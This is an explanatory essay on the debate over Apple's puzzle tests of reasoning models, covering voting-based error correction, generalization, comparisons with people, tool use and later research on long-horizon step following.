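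In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b worked through MD5, a standard procedure for turning a text into a short numerical fingerprint. It made more than 190 tool calls, each depending on the ones before. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to choose each call and copy long numbers exactly from one step to the next.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi into single moves. No model in Apple's tests could have fitted the full solution into one reply. Each call gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. A program discarded any reply that was too long or badly formatted, and repeated the question until one answer was three votes ahead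 of every other.

The system solved the puzzle without a mistake. The voting matters because one wrong move ruins the whole solution. If a single answer is right with probability p and errors are independent, an answer that leads by k votes is right with probability at least 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). With p at 99.9% and a lead of three, the error rate is about one in a billion moves, which gives a roughly 99.9% chance of getting all 1,048,575 right, compared with practically zero without voting.

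Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate for a single move stayed about the same as they added disks, when the model started fresh on each move given the current position. This suggests that larger puzzles are hard because the model has to keep a long solution going in one reply. But their program kept track of the position and counted the votes, and the prompt supplied the strategy, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4.1 mini could have solved the puzzle by itself.

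## Is this reasoning, and do tools change the answer?

Apple's tests show that reasoning models fail on puzzles once these get long or awkward enough. Whether that means they don't reason depends on what the word means, and people in this dispute use it in at least four ways:

| Meaning of "reasoning" | What would count as evidence | Could Apple's puzzles test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a known procedure without error | Many correct steps in a row | Yes |
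| Solving problems unlike the training data | Correct answers to new problems | In part, since the puzzles are old and well known |
| Writing steps that actually produce the answer | A different answer when someone alters the steps | No, since the researchers read the traces but didn't alter them |
| Understanding the problem | No agreed test, though explaining a solution or coping with changed rules would help | Barely |

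The reasoning models beat the ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, so writing a trace evidently helps. That doesn't show that a model relied on the particular steps it wrote.

Apple set some River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, which could have served as an accidental test of understanding. A solver who understood the puzzle might have pointed out that it was impossible, but the researchers scored only lists of moves, so a model that did this would have got no credit.

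### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks can generalize within the range of their training data but tend to fail outside it. In an experiment he published in 1999, seven-month-old infants extrapolated in a way that the standard networks of the time could not. He sees Apple's results as the same failure in a newer kind of model.

Subbarao Kambhampati's criticism is mainly about the traces. As Marcus summarizes it, Kambhampati has shown that the steps a model writes don't always match what it does, and that a trace can look correct and still end in a wrong answer. He thinks people are too quick to call this text "thinking". In a message Marcus quotes, he describes reasoning models as learning to "approximate the unfolding of an algorithm". An approximation can follow the real algorithm for a while and then diverge, which would fit the Hanoi answers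 that go wrong after dozens of correct moves.

Marcus's claim is hard to check on commercial models because outsiders don't know what is in their training data. Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, avoided this problem by training small models on Apple's four puzzles at sizes 1 to 7 and testing them at sizes 8 to 10. A version of T5, an older Google model, solved 97% of new Blocks World puzzles at the sizes it had trained on and 81% of the larger ones. Accuracy was lower on the larger puzzles, as Marcus would expect, but it didn't collapse. On River Crossing, every model scored zero even at the sizes it had trained on, so unfamiliar sizes can't explain that failure. These models are far smaller than Claude or DeepSeek-R1, which may fail for other reasons.

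Lawrence Chan raised a more direct objection to Apple's suggestion that the models had seen too few River Crossing puzzles. Solutions for three pairs are easy to find online, including on Wikipedia, under older names such as "jealous husbands", yet Claude failed with three pairs. Chan thinks the models did worse on River Crossing because it requires searching for a solution, whereas a solver can complete the Tower of Hanoi by repeating a simple procedure. This explains more than Apple's suggestion does, though familiarity may matter too.

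Marcus also asks why anyone should expect a model that can't reliably do something as basic as Hanoi to get military strategy or molecular biology right. This assumes that whatever is harder for people is also harder for models. Apple's results count against any single scale of difficulty, since Claude could solve a 31-move puzzle and fail an 11-move one. But they do support his narrower warning that users have to keep testing.

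### What a failed test can prove

Chan places the Apple paper in a long line of claims that neural networks have fundamental limits. Typically, researchers show that a network fails on a small artificial problem and conclude that the whole approach must fail. Many of those failures disappeared as models grew and researchers worked on them. In 2020, for example, GPT-3 could barely do two-digit arithmetic. Chan thinks anyone who claims a fundamental limit needs a mathematical proof or a strong trend, and a reason to expect the limit to persist despite researchers' efforts to remove it.

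Chan also rejects the choice between true reasoning and mere memorization. Anyone with limited time relies on rules of thumb, and some of these carry over to new situations much better than others. For him, the useful question is how well a model's rules of thumb work on the tasks people care about. He doubts he could write out 1,023 Hanoi moves without a mistake, and says he would write a program instead. He accepts that models may have a real limit on following long procedures by hand, but considers that a much smaller claim than saying they can't reason.

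The history Chan describes is a good reason for caution, though it can't show that this particular weakness will go away. The trend so far supports his view, since Sinha and colleagues found that newer models could complete far more steps before failing.

Mowshowitz objects less to the experiments than to how Shojaee and colleagues presented them. One post on X, which he says had 12 million views, announced that Apple had proved that these models don't reason and only memorize patterns. Kevin Bryan blamed the media for such readings, but Mowshowitz blames the abstract. Shojaee and colleagues don't claim to have proved this, and they treat pattern matching as an open question in their introduction. But they share the blame for the misreading, because they called the paper "The Illusion of Thinking" and wrote of "complete accuracy collapse" in the abstract.

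Mowshowitz also argues that a success shows a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that it didn't do the task in that test. He was responding to Colin Fraser, who had argued that anyone who can reliably carry out a sequence of logical steps can solve the Tower of Hanoi, so a model that can't solve it can't carry out such a sequence. Fraser's argument ignores the length of the sequence. Claude reliably carried out 31 steps and failed at 255, which shows at most that it couldn't reliably carry out a sequence that long. Failing repeatedly over 25 tries is decent evidence of that, and Mowshowitz accepts that failures often count as evidence.

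Willison thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the models are "really" reasoning, because a dispute isn't worth having if a change of name would end it. Fraser replied that the AI companies had chosen the grand names, and suggested "long output mode" instead. Even with that name, users would still need to know how long a procedure a model can follow and whether they can rely on the steps it writes.

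### Newer models on Apple's puzzles

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* tests six reasoning models on three of Apple's puzzles, graded by difficulty. On the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got through level 4. On River Crossing, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed reliable while the others often failed. On Checker Jumping, GPT-5 Pro kept succeeding to a higher level than the other models, several of which failed as early as level 2.

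The researchers conclude that the models depend on brittle rules of thumb. They expected genuine reasoning to get worse gradually as puzzles grew, and pattern matching to fail abruptly. But occasional random mistakes also cause an abrupt collapse, as their own formula implies. The uneven results across puzzles are better evidence for their view. GPT-5 Pro did well on River Crossing but collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi, which should not happen to a model with one general method for solving puzzles.

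In *LEAD* (2026), Pushkin and Abbé looked more closely at where newer models go wrong. Both have Apple affiliations, but neither was an author of the original paper. They barred tools and put the winning strategy in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. In one version of the test, a model made a single move per request, starting from the current position. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any move.

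In Checker Jumping, by contrast, the models got most moves right almost every time but got a few wrong more than half the time. This happened with o4-mini from 12 checkers a side and with GPT-5.2 at 15. Asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer had worked for Meyerson and colleagues on the Tower of Hanoi, but it didn't help with these moves because the most common answer was wrong. Different models also had trouble with different moves, so the positions weren't simply hard in themselves.

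Pushkin and Abbé got models to solve larger puzzles by asking for eight moves at a time whenever a model's answers disagreed, and combining the overlapping predictions. With this method, o4-mini solved puzzles with up to 13 checkers a side, which take 195 moves. It had managed at most 11 checkers a side when making one move at a time.

A model that gets the same position wrong most of the time, with the rule in front of it, isn't applying the rule consistently, so these errors aren't just random slips. Iman Mirzadeh, who co-led the original Apple study, had told Marcus much the same about the older models: "their process is not logical and intelligent". However, the newer models got much further than those in Apple's tests, which had collapsed at four checkers a side. The newer models had a program feeding them each position, and o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got further at a low reasoning setting.

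### The comparison with people

Several critics pointed out that people fail at long Hanoi puzzles too. Ryan Greenblatt said that a person given a few hours would fail the largest ones. If someone can fully understand the Tower of Hanoi and still slip somewhere in 1,023 moves, a slip doesn't show a lack of understanding.

Marcus insists that machines should be more reliable than people. He also replies that people often fail for lack of memory, whereas these systems have gigabytes of it. A model can't use that memory as an ordinary program would, because it has to work from the text in front of it. But that text includes its own trace, where it could have written down the contents of the pegs after every move. Mowshowitz quotes a critic who compared the task to solving the puzzle entirely in your head, but solving it with pencil and paper is a closer comparison.

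Mirzadeh told Marcus that the Apple team was objecting to the models' failure to follow an algorithm even when they were given it. The team wasn't arguing that models lack intelligence because they have limits and people don't. However, Apple didn't test people on the same prompts, and the critics relied on impressions of what people can do. Comparing the models with people is also a much weaker defense on River Crossing, where 11 crossings are few enough for a careful person to check one by one.

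### Giving the models tools

Willison had said that reasoning models become more interesting when they have tools. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, in effect tested this on Apple's puzzles. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 with their non-reasoning counterparts, giving each model five tries at each size under four conditions:

- The model had no tools.
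- It had a scratchpad, which let it write part of the answer, leave itself notes and carry on in a new reply, up to five times.
- It wrote code and then worked through the code itself, without running it.
- It wrote a Python program, which an interpreter ran.

DeepSeek-R1 solved this many puzzles out of five:

| Puzzle | No tools | Scratchpad | Working through its own code | Python interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
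| Hanoi, 7 disks | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanoi, 9 disks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Blocks World, 5 blocks | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Blocks World, 9 blocks | 0 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| River Crossing, 3 pairs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| River Crossing, 5 pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Checker Jumping, 3 a side | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On nine-disk Hanoi, R1 could write a correct program every time but failed when it had to work through code itself, so its problem was carrying out the steps. The scratchpad didn't help either, though it gave the model much more room to write.

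The Blocks World results support Willison best. With nine blocks, R1 solved none of the puzzles without tools and all five with Python. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model, solved only one in five with Python. The reasoning version of Qwen 3 also solved all five with Python, while the ordinary version solved two. Reasoning and tools together did much better than either alone, apparently because the reasoning models wrote better programs.

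Five tries is a small sample, and Song and colleagues go too far when they say that reasoning models with tools did better at every level of difficulty. All four models scored full marks on the Tower of Hanoi with Python but zero on Checker Jumping by every method. That zero is strange, because three checkers a side have only 140 possible arrangements, which a simple program could search. The prompts or the scoring may have been faulty. The researchers also report that R1 solved River Crossing for seven to 13 pairs, but they say they kept Apple's boat sizes, and those puzzles have no solution with a three-person boat.

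Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), at the drug company Pfizer, had already blamed Apple's results on the lack of tools. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* accepted the data but argued that the collapse came from the test set-up, not a built-in limit on reasoning. The Decoder reports that in the Pfizer group's own experiments, models also solved harder puzzles once they had tools.

### Apple's reply, and Marcus's

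Shojaee and colleagues say they wanted to examine how the models reason, and that tools make a model more helpful without improving its reasoning. They compare the puzzles to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. A student might complain that software gives the answer instantly, but the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. Marcus made the same comparison, in much the same words, in June 2025.

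The comparison justifies testing models without tools. It is less convincing as a defence of these particular puzzles, because a sensible teacher sets short problems and doesn't fail a student for one slip in a thousand lines. A student who wrote a working integration program would have shown some understanding, unless the program came from memory. A model's Tower of Hanoi program probably would come from memory, since the code is widely available online.

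Shojaee and colleagues also appeal to the Chinese room, philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. The replies make sense to readers outside, but the person understands none of them. The Apple team takes this to show that a model could use tools well without comprehending the problem. But the person in the room succeeds by following written rules exactly, which is what Apple asked the models to do when it supplied the algorithm. If following rules isn't understanding, then a perfect score on the Tower of Hanoi wouldn't have shown understanding either.

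They then ask how a model that can't carry out steps reliably could write complex code or coordinate several tools. R1's results suggest that such a model can still write short programs. By the end of 2025 Willison was reporting that reasoning models could trace bugs through large programs, which is a much harder test. The Apple team does see value in tools when no existing program solves the problem and the model has to work one out.

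Marcus calls success through code "a huge win for neurosymbolic AI", his long-favoured approach of combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. A language model that writes a Python program and runs it fits that description. Song and colleagues' results support him on exact tasks like these, where the combination did far better than the network alone. They don't show that developers need to build symbolic methods into the network, since an ordinary interpreter was enough. Marcus adds that the combination still isn't reliable or general, and DeepSeek-V3's one success in five on Blocks World supports this for that model.

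Later research mostly favours handing exact work to a program. *The Deterministic Horizon*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 12 AI systems and eight kinds of task. Accuracy collapsed after roughly 19 to 31 exact steps. Further training didn't fix this, but using tools was far more reliable. That threshold can't apply to every task, because GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps of simple addition in Sinha and colleagues' test.

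Tools also create problems. *The Reasoning Trap* reports that training a model to reason better made it more likely to call tools that didn't exist or didn't suit the task, even when the training was in mathematics and involved no tools. In *From Proof to Program* (2025), tools raised final scores by up to 19.3 percentage points, but the models' written reasoning became shallower, and it was less coherent the more often they called a tool. A model can therefore reach a correct answer while giving a poor argument for it.

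### Mathematics since the Apple paper

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google models won the olympiad golds that Willison praised, working on new problems without tools. These results are good evidence that models can solve unfamiliar problems on their own, an ability Apple's puzzles could hardly test. They are weaker evidence against Marcus's view of training data, because new olympiad problems still resemble old ones.

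In September 2025, models from the same two companies did similarly well at the International Collegiate Programming Contest. The problems were again new, but this time the models could run code. By the Apple team's standard, this use of tools has some value, because nobody had published programs that solved those problems.

Willison believed the companies hadn't released the exact models they used in these contests, but thought GPT-5 Pro should be close to OpenAI's. GPT-5 Pro also collapsed on the harder Tower of Hanoi puzzles. If the two models are similar, a model can fail at a long, simple procedure and still do well at difficult mathematics, which weakens Marcus's inference from the Tower of Hanoi to harder work.

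The contest results don't show whether a model's written steps produce its answers. This matters less for a proof, because mathematicians can check the argument however the model arrived at it.
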